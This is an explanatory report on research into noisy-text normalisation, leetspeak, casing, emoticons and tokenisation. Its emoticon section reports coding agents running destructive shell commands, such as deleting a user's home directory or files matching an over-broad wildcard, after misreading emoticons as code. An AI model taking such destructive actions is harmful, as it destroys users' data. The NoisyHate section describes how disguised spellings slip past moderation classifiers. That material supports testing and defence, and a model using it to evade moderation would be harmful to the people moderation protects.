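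1. **Context.** The candidate at position i in BERT's list gets 1 − i/5,000. The tenth word scores 0.998 and the 2,000th scores 0.6. The researchers use this gentle slope because the right word is often some way down the list.
2. **Sound.** The program compares the codes of the two words, giving Metaphone a weight of 60% and two versions of Soundex 20% each.
3. **Spelling.** It combines edit distance with other measures of how many characters the words share and in what order.

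Sound counts for 65% of the similarity score and spelling for 35%. The program then adjusts the similarity score according to whether the first and last letters match and multiplies it by the context score.

The adjustment seems to contain a mistake. The researchers want to raise the similarity when both letters match, but their formula squares it, which makes a number between 0 and 1 smaller (0.8 becomes 0.64). When neither letter matches, the formula takes the square root, which raises 0.8 to about 0.89. The two operations may just be swapped in the paper, but anyone who copies the formula will penalise the better candidates.

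One version of the program checks only words missing from a dictionary of 59,493 entries. It is faster, but it never corrects "wit" in "i m wit her" because "wit" is in the dictionary. The other version checks every word. The researchers report accuracies of 86.7% and 83.2% for their two strategies, based on volunteers' rankings of the output. These scores are hard to compare with those from a collection where annotators decided the correct answers in advance.

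### One digit, several readings

A table of shapes would turn "b4", which Nguyen and Chen list as leetspeak, into "ba" instead of "before". In some messages "b4" is neither leetspeak nor a phonetic spelling:

| Text | What the digit stands for |
|---|---|
| reply b4 noon | The sound of "four", giving "before" |
| that was a b4d idea | The shape of an A, giving "bad" |
| pawn to b4 | Itself, as part of the name of a chess square |
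| add b4 to b9 | Itself, as part of the name of a spreadsheet cell |
| take 2 4 pain | "2" is a number and "4" is "for" |

The last example is the most awkward, because replacing both digits with sound-alike words gives "take to for pain", while leaving them unchanged makes the message look like a dose of 24. A program should keep all the readings until it has checked the context. Doshi and colleagues read every "4" as "for" when they compare sounds, which works for "b4" but not for "M4T3R14L".

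### Abbreviations

A shortening keeps some letters of the original word, usually in the same order. To find candidates for "smth", a program can therefore search for words that contain "s", "m", "t" and "h" in that order, with any letters between them, such as "something", "smooth", "Smith" and "sympathy". It can then usually choose between them from the context, since only "something" is likely in "I need smth to eat". This works even if "smth" is new to the program.

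When a word's ending is cut off, the possible full words are easier to find but can be harder to rank. The program looks for words that begin with the typed letters, and a short beginning fits many words. Doshi and colleagues give the example of "min", which means "minutes" in "the train leaves in 5 min" and "minimum" in "min 1 paper is required". "Congrats" needs one more rule, because the final "s" belongs to "congratulations" but does not directly follow "congrat".

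Initials preserve far less of the original phrase. From "idk", a reader can infer only that the phrase probably has three words beginning with "i", "d" and "k". If a dictionary had 2,000 words beginning with "i", 3,000 with "d" and 500 with "k", they could form three billion such phrases. Grammar and context exclude nearly all of them, but having seen "idk" before is much more reliable. A program needs either a list of abbreviations or a language model trained on text where the phrase and its initials appeared in similar places.

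A list of this kind goes out of date because people keep inventing abbreviations. The table that Doshi and colleagues used had 321 expansions of common abbreviations, but none for abbreviations that became popular after they compiled it. A language model's training text likewise lacks phrases that appeared after it was collected, although the model may be able to guess their meaning from context. Shortenings are less of a problem, because the method used for "smth" also works on shortenings of new words once the full words are in the dictionary.

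The list may also give the wrong meaning. Doshi and colleagues' table expands "GM" to "good morning", but in "GM shares fell" it refers to a car company. They give the example of "bc", which stands for "because" in "it's hot bc it's humid" and for "British Columbia" in "I m living in bc". A system can address this by storing several expansions for each abbreviation, along with the unchanged form, and ranking them in context. Capitals help in edited text, but many people type "bc" the same way for both meanings.

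### Tests of language models

A large language model can propose a candidate and judge the context in one step. In tests from 2025 and 2026, whether this made separate tables and codes unnecessary depended on how much of the task the model had to do.

In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) asked twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the standard spelling of isolated noisy words. They tested five words for each of seven common types of variation, including dropped vowels, digits used for their sound and typing slips. Most models got every word right. Only the smallest, a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, scored below 90%. One of its answers was "wild" for "wld", which the researchers accept as reasonable without context.

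This check, part of a larger study, was easy because the researchers chose common forms and told the model in the prompt that each had a standard spelling. The test included no leetspeak or phrasal abbreviations.

In running text, a system must also find the noisy words and leave the others alone. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems on labelled social media text in 17 languages or language mixtures. Its main measure is the error reduction rate, which is the number of correct replacements minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of the words that needed replacing. Leaving the text unchanged scores 0, and a perfect system scores 100.

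| System | English | Average of all 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table alone | 64.9 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 3 without the table | 52.1 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.3 without the table | 54.2 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5 without the table | 57.3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o without the table | 58.6 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o with the table | 69.4 | 53.5 |
| ÚFAL, a smaller model trained for the task | 70.4 | 53.6 |

The lookup table replaces a word with the form annotators chose most often for it in the training data. On English it beat all four language models, partly because the same few forms, such as "u", recur so often. The table also reproduces the annotators' preferences, such as expanding "lol". A language model gets only a handful of examples in its prompt, so it can lose points for a sensible answer that the annotators didn't choose.

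The lookup table was right 94% of the time when it replaced an English word, but its recall, roughly the share of noisy words it corrected, was only 69%. ÚFAL's recall was 79%, though slightly more of its replacements were wrong. The table can't correct a form that was missing from its training data, even in new text from the same collection. It would probably do worse on messages written several years later.

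The language models' most common error was choosing the wrong replacement, followed by changing a word that needed no change. Some words went uncorrected because the models gave no answer or did not follow the instructions. It therefore makes sense to score detection and replacement separately, since a better list of candidates won't stop a system from changing correct words.

Neither test shows how the strongest current models perform. The four models in *MultiLexNorm++* date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle running text better. The results do show that a near-perfect score on isolated words is no evidence that a model will normalise running text as well.

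### Outside English

Some of the same methods work in other languages. In examples from Buaphet and colleagues, an Indonesian writer shortens "semoga" (hopefully) to "smg" and "cepat" (quickly) to "cpt". A search for words that contain the abbreviation's letters in order would find both. A Vietnamese writer spells "vui" (fun) phonetically as "zui", and a program would need Vietnamese sound rules to recognise it.

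Initials are no easier to guess in French than in English, so a program can match "mdr" to "lol" only if it has encountered "mdr" before. In Japanese, "w" stands for laughter because it is the first letter of "warau" (to laugh) in the Latin alphabet, and people repeat it for stronger laughter. Buaphet and colleagues translate "www" as "lol", but a program made for English might take it for part of a web address. Their annotators kept "www" in a message where they changed another word to its standard form.

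The meaning of a digit can also depend on the language. In Arabic typed with Latin letters, "3" commonly stands for ع and "7" for ح, because the digits resemble those letters, so "mar7aba" is "marhaba" (hello). An English leetspeak table would convert the 7 to T and the 3 to E. Thai speakers type "555" for laughter because the Thai word for five is "ha". A system that serves several languages should identify the language before it interprets the digits, although this is difficult when a message has only a few words or mixes two languages.

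Results vary widely between languages. With the lookup table, GPT-4o scored 80.0 on Vietnamese and 44.0 on Thai, but −8.7 on Korean, where it made more wrong replacements than right ones. ÚFAL scored 39.2 on Japanese, compared with GPT-4o's 22.5, but only 6.9 on Thai. Buaphet and colleagues attribute ÚFAL's weakness on Thai and Korean to its processing text as bytes, because each character in those scripts takes several bytes.

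Japanese is written without spaces between words, so a program must also decide where a noisy word begins and ends before it can look for candidates. *Comprehensive Evaluation on Lexical Normalization* (2025) introduced a collection of 21,402 Japanese sentences for testing this. Both kinds of model tested were usually right when they made a correction, but models that generate text one token at a time found more of the words that needed correcting, while compact models that only analyse the input were faster.

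Adding languages to one model can also reduce its accuracy. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) trained a small character-level model on one to twelve languages without changing its size. Accuracy per language peaked with a few languages and fell steadily as more were added. A much larger model may have enough capacity for all twelve.

### Disguised abuse

Decoding is harder when the writer wants people to understand a word and software to miss it. Ye and colleagues built NoisyHate to test moderation systems on disguised spellings that people had really used. They combined human spellings with existing comments in four steps:

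1. They took comments from Jigsaw, a public collection of about two million comments with toxicity ratings, and removed those with non-standard words.
2. They used a BERT model to find the word in each comment that most affected its toxicity score.
3. They replaced this word with a variant that people had written on social media. The program that found these variants grouped words by sound and spelling. This step produced 2,120 sentences.
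4. They asked five crowd workers to compare each sentence with the clean version. After removing sentences where workers could not locate the changed word, the researchers had 1,707 left. The workers' ratings kept 1,339 of them, or 78.4%.

People wrote the variants in NoisyHate, but a program inserted them into the comments, so it belongs to the hybrid category of noise that Sperduti and Moreo describe. The last step was necessary because grouping by sound had produced some unsuitable pairs. Workers also rejected over 30% of the sentences in which the writer had left letters out or replaced them with digits or symbols. Readers evidently find some disguised spellings much less natural than "M4T3R14L", with its carefully chosen digits.

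The researchers then gave the clean and disguised sentences to three systems, counting a sentence as detected if its toxicity score was above 0.5. Perspective, a commercial moderation service from Jigsaw and Google, detected 81.4% of the clean sentences and 67.2% of the disguised ones. RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, detected the most clean sentences, 91.5%. On disguised text, BERT came second to Perspective with 55.7%, so RoBERTa detected at most that many. A team that chose a system by its results on clean comments would have picked RoBERTa, and its detection rate would have fallen by at least 35 percentage points on disguised text.

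All the sentences were toxic, so the test measures missed abuse but not false alarms, and a system could score 100% by flagging everything. The method may also have been unfair to BERT and RoBERTa, because another BERT model selected the words to disguise. On the other hand, only one word in each sentence was disguised, and people who want to avoid moderation may change several.

Moderation systems also change. Ye and colleagues repeated some older attacks on Perspective and found that several no longer worked. In an earlier study, a small misspelling lowered one comment's score from 0.84 to 0.20, but in 2022 the misspelled comment scored 0.88. The figures in *NoisyHate* therefore describe the systems of that period, and a team should test the version it plans to use.

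One possible solution is to correct the text before moderation. Ye and colleagues counted how often each of four spelling correctors restored the original word. The table gives the results for two kinds of disguise and for all five kinds together.

| Corrector | Letters left out | Letters replaced by digits or symbols | All kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's search suggestions | 75.1% | 32.2% | 75.5% |
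| pyspellchecker | 48.0% | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| Bing Spell Check | 53.3% | 42.6% | 63.3% |
| NeuSpell, a neural network | 55.0% | 44.8% | 58.3% |

Google and pyspellchecker have similar overall scores, but their strengths are almost opposite. The researchers suggest that pyspellchecker does well because it always replaces an unfamiliar word with its best guess, while the other tools make no correction when their confidence is low. Always guessing does little harm in NoisyHate, where the rest of each sentence contains only standard words. In ordinary messages, which contain names, new slang and foreign words, it would change many words that were already right.

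## Capital letters, repeated letters, emoticons and chosen spellings that carry meaning

A program that replaces "soooo" with "so" recovers the word but loses the emphasis. In each of the table's five pairs of messages, a small difference in form changes what a reader understands.

| With the form | Without it | What the form adds |
|---|---|---|
| I left it with Grace | I left it with grace | A capital marks a person's name |
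| I'm FINE | I'm fine | Capitals add stress, and perhaps a hint that the writer is annoyed |
| I'm soooo tired | I'm so tired | Repetition adds intensity |
| you're late :) | you're late | The emoticon adds a friendly tone |
| workin on it | working on it | The spelling adds a casual tone, and perhaps the writer's accent |

Many programs convert text to lowercase before processing it, which removes the difference in the first two rows. Both messages about Grace become "i left it with grace", so nobody can tell whether the writer left something with a person or left somewhere gracefully. "I'm FINE" and "I'm fine" also become identical, so a sentiment analysis program must give the irritated message and the reassuring one the same score.

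### Capitals

Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, measured how much a program that finds names depends on capitals. They trained it on news text and tested it on the same articles twice, once as published and once in small letters. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of the names it marked that were right) and recall (the share of the real names that it found):

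F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lowercasing only the test text reduced F1 from 92.45 to 34.46 on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of this loss came from the mismatch between the training text and the test text, since F1 was 89.32 when the training text was lowercased as well. The surrounding words can therefore supply most of the information that capitals provide if a program learns to use them.

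Training on both ordinary and lower-case text gave the best average, with 91.67 on ordinary text and 89.31 on lower-case text. It also helped with tweets, where people use capitals inconsistently, raising F1 from 58.63 to 66.14. Using only lower-case text reduced F1 on tweets to 53.13, which suggests that the capitals in tweets are still useful. These figures come from a 2019 system. Current language models have seen far more lower-case chat, so they probably depend less on capitals.

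People are more likely to write names in lowercase on social media than in news text, according to *Analysis of Named Entity Recognition and Linking for Tweets* (2014). The capitals are hardest to restore when a name is also an ordinary noun, as with "grace" or "apple".

All-capitals text causes a similar problem because every word looks like a name. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) describes a test of a free name-finding tool on aviation records typed in capitals. The tool found some names in the original records but labelled them all as organisations. When the researchers converted the records to lowercase, it found none.

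Casing can also affect how well a language model answers questions. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) compares fifteen ways of changing the letter case in prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. On the ARC science questions, the model scored 72.65% with the usual prompts, 83.76% with the best scheme and 41.88% with the worst. The scores move in steps of about 0.85 points, which implies only about 117 questions. A difference of a few points could therefore be chance, but the difference between the best and worst schemes is far too large for that. On a reading comprehension test, the share of exact answers stayed between 27.97% and 30.51%. Some of the effect may come from tokenisation, since capitals often change how a tokeniser splits a word.

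### Repeated letters

In plain text, where bold and italics are often unavailable, writers use capitals and repeated letters for emphasis. Brody and Diakopoulos (2011), in *Cooooooooooooooollllllllllllll!!!!!!!!!!!!!! Using Word Lengthening to Detect Sentiment in Microblogs*, studied repeated letters in half a million tweets from 9 March 2011. They found stretched words in four steps:

1. They reduced every run of the same letter to a single letter, so "niiiice" became "nice" and "realllly" became "realy".
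2. They grouped all the words that gave the same result.
3. They discarded groups in which no word had the same letter three times in a row, since these probably contained only misspellings, such as "committe".
4. They treated the most frequent spelling in each group as the standard form.

Removing rare words left 3,727 groups. "Nice" had 76 spellings. Stretched words appeared in 17.44% of the tweets. This figure may be somewhat too high because the method also grouped "god" with "good" and "too" with "to". A stricter count, limited to dictionary words with at least two extra letters, found stretched words in 4.4% of the tweets.

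To test whether people stretch words that express feelings, the researchers used an existing list of 6,878 opinion and emotion words. Words on the list had an average of 2.41 spellings, compared with 1.79 for other words, a statistically significant difference. But common words have more chances to appear in several spellings, and the comparison does not adjust for this.

How often people stretched each kind of word is better evidence. Brody and Diakopoulos found 25,101 instances of dictionary words with at least two extra letters, and 12,105 of these, or 48%, were words on the sentiment list. Their totals imply that listed words made up only about 14% of all the words in the tweets, so people stretched sentiment words much more often than their frequency would predict. The researchers converted the tweets to lowercase and removed the punctuation, so their results don't cover capitals or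 repeated punctuation, as in "NICE" or "nice!!!!".

Repetition makes a feeling stronger, but the words determine whether it is positive or negative. Wang and Dragut (2026), in *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis*, give the examples "I loooove my new phone case" and "SOOOO bummed", the second from a tweet about missing a party. They found repeated letters or punctuation in 13.36% of tweets, 11.28% of restaurant reviews and 4.32% of electronics reviews.

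They then tested whether sentences with repetition better indicate a writer's overall opinion. They gave a model one sentence with repetition from a review and asked it whether the whole review was positive or negative. For comparison, they gave it a random sentence without repetition from the same review.

| Reader | Accuracy with repetition | Accuracy without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.01% | 85.50% |
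| GPT-4 | 86.26% | 86.20% |
| RoBERTa | 85.94% | 84.40% |
| Llama 2 | 76.25% | 70.41% |

GPT-4 shows almost none of the advantage that Wang and Dragut describe as consistent. They also tested three smaller models on five kinds of text, and accuracy was lower for the sentences with repetition in five of the fifteen comparisons.

The two sentences in each comparison also have different words, so the test can't isolate the effect of the repeated letters. People may stretch words in the sentences where they state their opinion most clearly. A paired test would compare results for the same sentence written once with "loooove" and once with "love".

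### Chosen spellings and the writer's identity

Spelling can also affect what readers think of the writer. "Workin" and "working" have the same literal meaning, but in American English, people associate the "-in" pronunciation with the South and tend to think the speaker sounds less intelligent. Nguyen and Rosseel tested whether language models make the same kinds of judgement as people.

Researchers wrote 70 pairs of short tweets that differed in one word, such as "This is great" and "This is gr8". In September 2023, 217 people born in the United Kingdom rated a selection of the pairs. They scored each tweet's formality and the writer's carefulness from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age. The non-standard spelling lowered average formality from 66.2 to 22.0, carefulness from 74.8 to 32.8, and guessed age from 33.3 to 22.4 years.

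The researchers gave the same pairs to twelve language models. The next table shows how many points people and GPT-5 took off for five of the seven kinds of spelling.

| Kind of spelling | Formality, people | Formality, GPT-5 | Carefulness, people | Carefulness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit for its sound (gr8) | 55.6 | 48.8 | 34.4 | 61.8 |
| Dropped "g" (doin) | 47.5 | 42.4 | 41.0 | 53.1 |
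| Vowels left out (wknd) | 48.8 | 35.8 | 42.5 | 60.2 |
| Swapped letters (certianly) | 29.7 | 33.2 | 50.1 | 72.0 |
| Neighbouring key (shpuld) | 36.1 | 31.4 | 57.5 | 72.7 |

People considered "gr8" very informal but not especially careless, and typing slips less informal but more careless. This suggests that readers distinguish chosen spellings from accidents. GPT-5 made a similar distinction but took off many more points for carefulness, including more for "gr8" than people did for any kind of slip.

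Nguyen and Rosseel compared the ratings as a whole using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the tweets in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.845 with people's, averaged over the three qualities, but a simple program that gave every standard spelling 99 or 100 and every other spelling 0 or 1 still scored 0.717.

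The researchers therefore also compared the difference between the two ratings in each pair, to test whether a model correctly estimates how much each spelling matters. On this measure, the simple program scored −0.059. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest, at 0.579, followed by GPT-5 at 0.524, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.414. When GPT-5 was given only one tweet at a time, as it would be in most real conversations, its score fell to 0.166.

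It is unclear how high a model could score, because people also disagree with one another. One person's differences correlated at only 0.25 to 0.42 with the average of everyone else's, depending on the quality. That range can't be compared directly with the models' scores, which use averages of many ratings on both sides.

The models did well when asked for the standard forms, so failure to recognise the words doesn't explain their ratings. In another check, the researchers replaced the non-standard words with invented ones, such as "biing" for "doin". GPT-5's ratings still correlated with people's at 0.796, but the correlation for the differences fell to −0.012. Its agreement with people about the size of the effect therefore depended on the actual spellings, not just on the presence of an odd word.

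The study marked the words and told both people and models that spelling was the subject, which would not happen in ordinary use. It also did not test whether a model gives worse answers to someone who types "gr8".

### The tilde that became a home directory

Emoticons use the same characters as computer commands, so a program that can run commands may treat an emoticon as part of an instruction. *False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks a coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands, to do some testing, which includes creating a directory called "tmp". Afterwards, the user tells the agent to delete the directory and adds a tilde (~) for a relaxed tone. In Unix commands, a tilde stands for the user's home directory. The agent, which runs on GPT-4.1-mini, deletes the whole home directory instead of "tmp".

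To find out how often models make such mistakes, the researchers built a test in four steps:

1. They took about 62,000 emoticons from a public collection and kept 20,522 that contained symbols common in code.
2. They described 21 kinds of programming task, many of them risky, such as deleting files or changing a database.
3. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write conversations for each task, with a gap for an emoticon at the end of the last request. After another model had checked them, 263 templates remained.
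4. They filled the gaps with emoticons, favouring those that looked most like code. This gave 3,757 prompts.

Six models each received every prompt five times and produced 112,710 responses in total. A response counted as confused if its code was invalid or did something different from the reference answer. When valid code was not identical to the reference answer, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether it did the same thing.

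| Result | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68,750 | 61.0% |
| Valid but wrong code, high harm | 20,552 | 18.2% |
| Valid but wrong code, low harm | 18,984 | 16.8% |
| Invalid code | 3,938 | 3.5% |
| Request for clarification | 486 | 0.4% |

On average, 38.6% of responses were confused, ranging from 34.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 43.8% for GLM-4.6. About 91% of the confused responses contained code that a syntax checker would accept. Gemini rated 52.0% of this code as high in harm, meaning it had broader effects than the reference answer or different ones, such as deleting other files. When the researchers compared 100 of the automatic labels with human judgements, Cohen's kappa was 0.94.

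Jiang and colleagues suggest that Claude and Qwen3-Coder did better than the other models largely because they asked for clarification. This can explain only part of Claude's advantage, because Claude asked for clarification in only about 2% of its responses. Claude made 389 of the 486 requests, and the other five models, including Qwen3-Coder, made the remaining 97, so clarification can hardly explain Qwen3-Coder's result.

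### What the 38.6% measures

The researchers chose emoticons that looked like code and put them in tasks where a mistake was likely, so the figure does not estimate how often emoticons cause errors in ordinary use. They also surveyed 60 software developers who regularly use language models for coding. Fourteen (23.3%) had used emoticons with a coding assistant, but only two did so every day.

It may also overstate the effect of the emoticons within the test, because Jiang and colleagues report no results for the same prompts without them. Some responses might have been wrong anyway, since they deliberately made the requests vague. For example, one conversation ends with "Now remove" followed by "!o~o!", and the model has to work out from an earlier message that the user means a particular software image.

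Sending the 263 templates without emoticons to each model five times, as a control, would have added only 7,890 responses, or 7%. If 15% of those had been wrong, for example, the emoticons would account for roughly 24 percentage points of the 38.6%.

There is still clear evidence that emoticons cause some of the errors, because parts of them appear in the commands. In one case the user asked to remove ".cache_temp" and added an emoticon that began with an asterisk. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a command to remove ".cache_temp*", which also deletes anything else whose name begins with ".cache_temp".

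However, the paper sometimes exaggerates the danger. In another example, GLM-4.6 wrote a command that would delete every file whose name ends in a hyphen. The researchers say this could destroy "backup-2024)" and two other files, but the command would not delete them because all three names end in a bracket.

The results for different kinds of conversation are also easy to misread:

| Kind of conversation | Range across the six models |
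|---|---|
| A single message | 43.2% to 49.1% |
| Several messages, none involving the symbol | 27.1% to 31.6% |
| Several messages, with an earlier technical use of the symbol | 22.4% to 26.2% |

Jiang and colleagues call these figures confusion rates and conclude that models do better with more context. But the three figures for each model add up to about 100%, so they are shares of the confused responses. If each kind of conversation supplied a third of the prompts, models would have been confused by roughly half of the single messages. The researchers started with equal numbers of templates but don't report how many of each kind remained after checking, or how many prompts each produced.

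The same problem affects their finding that file deletion was the most error-prone task, with figures of 14.8% to 18.6%. These figures can't be error rates, because Claude was confused in 34.2% of its responses overall, yet its highest figure for any task was 18.6%. File deletion may have a large share of the errors partly because it had more prompts.

### Agents and attempted fixes

The researchers also tested whether agent software around a model would prevent these mistakes. They took 105 prompts that had already caused errors in GPT-4.1-mini and gave them to agents built on that model with two common toolkits. The LangChain agent still failed on 80 of them (76.2%) and the CAMEL agent on 71 (67.6%). These rates apply only to prompts that had already caused an error, not to prompts in general. The small improvement may not be due to the agents, since a model's answers vary and some prompts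 would probably succeed on a second attempt.

Jiang and colleagues then tried three changes to the instructions, using 210 prompts. In one, they told the model to think step by step. In another, called ReAct, they told it to separate its reasoning from its actions. In the last, they warned it that the user often types emoticons and that it should not mistake them for code.

| Instructions | Average confused | Largest improvement | Largest deterioration |
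|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.0% | – | – |
| Think step by step | 42.2% | 2.0 points (DeepSeek) | 3.1 points (Claude) |
| ReAct | 41.6% | 2.8 points (Gemini) | 2.3 points (Claude) |
| Warning about emoticons | 41.6% | 3.9 points (Gemini) | 3.6 points (GLM) |

The averages barely changed, and with only 210 prompts many of the differences between models could be chance. The researchers think the confusion may come from how models represent these symbols internally, which instructions can't easily change. Many of the errors may instead have come from the vague requests, and a warning about emoticons would not prevent those. The missing control would help decide between these explanations.

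The basic instructions may also have made the problem worse. They called for minimal answers, preferably commands or code, with no extra text unless the user asked for it, which discourages a model from asking what the user meant. The researchers kept this wording in the versions with a warning or step-by-step thinking. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers build agents that notice ambiguous requests and ask for confirmation, but they did not test this.

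## What tokenisation does to noisy words

A noisy form sometimes takes up more tokens than the word it stands for. "lol" can be a single token, as "reading" usually is, but GPT-2's tokeniser and many later ones split "R34D1NG" into at least five. The number of tokens depends on fixed rules about where to split text and on a vocabulary learned from other text.

### The rules that come first

Most tokenisers start by cutting text into rough pieces, a step called pre-tokenisation, and no token can cross one of these cuts. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, document the rules of 14 widely used tokenisers. GPT-2's rules cut at spaces and wherever letters, digits and punctuation meet. GPT-4's rules also cut a run of digits after every third digit, and Gemma-2's separate all digits. The rules of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, cut only at spaces and punctuation. Applied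 to some noisy and standard forms, they give these pieces:

| Form | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | Gemma-2 | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reading, READING, sooo, lol | whole | whole | whole | whole |
| gr8 | gr, 8 | gr, 8 | gr, 8 | whole |
| R34D1NG | R, 34, D, 1, NG | R, 34, D, 1, NG | R, 3, 4, D, 1, NG | whole |
| 1337 | whole | 133, 7 | 1, 3, 3, 7 | whole |

The next stage can cut these pieces further but can't rejoin them. Under the first three sets of rules, "gr8" can therefore never become one token, however often people type it. The same happens to chemical formulas, which also mix letters and digits. GPT-2's tokeniser cuts "H2SO4" into "H", "2", "SO" and "4", whereas the tokeniser of BLOOM, another language model, doesn't separate letters from digits and produces "H2" and "SO4".

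Limiting number tokens to three digits means a vocabulary needs at most 1,110 of them (10 of one digit, 100 of two and 1,000 of three). Altıntaş and colleagues note that groups of three digits suit arithmetic better than dates. They suit leetspeak no better than dates, because "1337" is split into "133" and "7", which are ordinary number tokens, and the model has to learn that together they can mean "leet".

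### The learned vocabulary

The second stage joins the characters within each piece by repeating the merges that combined frequent pairs when the vocabulary was built. Suppose a toy tokeniser with GPT-2's rules has learned only twelve merges, in this order: i+n, in+g, s+o, r+e, a+d, re+ad, read+ing, l+o, lo+l, I+N, IN+G and o+o. It starts with single characters and applies the earliest merge first.

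| Form | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| reading | reading | 1 |
| READING | R, E, A, D, ING | 5 |
| R34D1NG | R, 3, 4, D, 1, N, G | 7 |
| sooo | so, oo | 2 |
| lol | lol | 1 |

"lol" becomes one token because the pairs l+o and lo+l were frequent in the toy tokeniser's training text. The program only counts strings, so it makes no difference that "lol" is informal. Altıntaş and colleagues similarly point out that a tokeniser trained on web pages full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a token for it than one trained on edited text. The merges for "reading" don't apply to "READING", since capital and small letters are different characters.

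Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of merges or more, and tokenisers can split the same word differently. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and mBERT all keep "doctor" as one token, but GPT-4o splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", Llama 3.2 splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro", and mBERT splits it into "doc" and "tro". An extra letter can also cause a split inside the original word. Most of the tokenisers split the old spelling "capitall" into "capit" and "all", although mBERT's keeps "capital" and adds "l". A stretched word such as "sooo" can be split inside or after the original word, and adding another "o" may change the pieces again.

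### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenisers

Comparing two existing models can't show how much these cuts matter, because the models also differ in size and training text. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, one for each tokeniser. All 14 had the same design and were trained on documents from the same collection of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish text, in the same order. If two tokenisers shared a token, that token started training with the same vector in both models.

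The main test has 40 simple multiple-choice questions, such as completing "The capital of France is". The researchers chose questions that over 70% of the models answered correctly. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and wrote changed versions of each, with typing slips, informal wording and other variations. With smaller sets for mathematics and science, the whole test has 4,941 items. The main measure is the relative drop in accuracy:

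drop = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on changed questions) / accuracy on clean questions

A model that correctly answers 38 of 40 clean questions and 30 of 40 changed ones has a drop of (0.95 − 0.75) / 0.95, or about 0.21. The table gives the drops for three of the eleven columns in the main results, and the average over all eleven.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | English spelling and grammar | English noise, such as typos | Unicode styling | Average of all eleven |
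|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Comma | 64,000 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
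| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2 | 256,128 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Aya | 255,029 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Average | | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Unicode styling replaces ordinary letters with special forms, such as circled or double-width letters, which computers store as different characters. It caused the largest average drop, 0.53, but the drop for XGLM was only 0.11. XGLM's tokeniser first applies NFKC, a standard conversion that replaces many styled characters with plain ones. The conversion can't be reversed (a superscript 2 becomes an ordinary 2), and it doesn't help with leetspeak, whose digits are already ordinary characters.

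TokenMonster had the lowest average drop in accuracy despite a small, English-only vocabulary. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it tends to give a word the same tokens whether or not it is capitalised or follows a space. Gemma-2's vocabulary, by contrast, has separate entries for such variants of "hello". But TokenMonster's model also had the lowest accuracy on clean questions, averaging 0.76 compared with 0.84 across all models.

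Weak models can look good on relative drop because they have less accuracy to lose. The researchers also tested existing models, and a small version of XGLM had the smallest average drop, 0.09, but answered only half of the clean questions correctly. The relative drop is therefore best reported with the clean accuracy.

### Abbreviations, repetition and casing

The paper's appendix breaks the English results down by type. OCR errors, which are misreadings of scanned pages, are the closest of these types to leetspeak because they include swaps such as 0 for O and 1 for I.

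| Change to the question | Average drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | 0.26 | 0.18 (GPT-4o) | 0.32 (TokenMonster, Comma) | 0.28 |
| Emoji in place of a word | 0.24 | 0.11 (Aya) | 0.33 (XGLM, Phi-3) | 0.32 |
| Letters repeated for emphasis | 0.21 | 0.08 (XGLM) | 0.36 (Qwen-3) | 0.11 |
| Colloquial wording | 0.16 | 0.10 (GPT-2) | 0.24 (Phi-3) | 0.15 |
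| OCR errors | 0.16 | 0.10 (TokenMonster, Llama-3.2) | 0.20 (Tekken, Phi-3, mBERT) | 0.18 |
| Capitalised text | 0.14 | −0.03 (TokenMonster) | 0.32 (XGLM) | 0.06 |
| Lower-case text | 0.07 | 0.00 (GPT-4o) | 0.11 (Phi-3, Llama-3.2, XGLM) | 0.06 |

ByT5 gives each byte its own token, so English text gets one token per letter. The model lost about half as much accuracy as the average on repeated letters, but slightly more than the average on abbreviations. A stretched word still contains all the letters of the original, while an abbreviation made of initials leaves most of them out.

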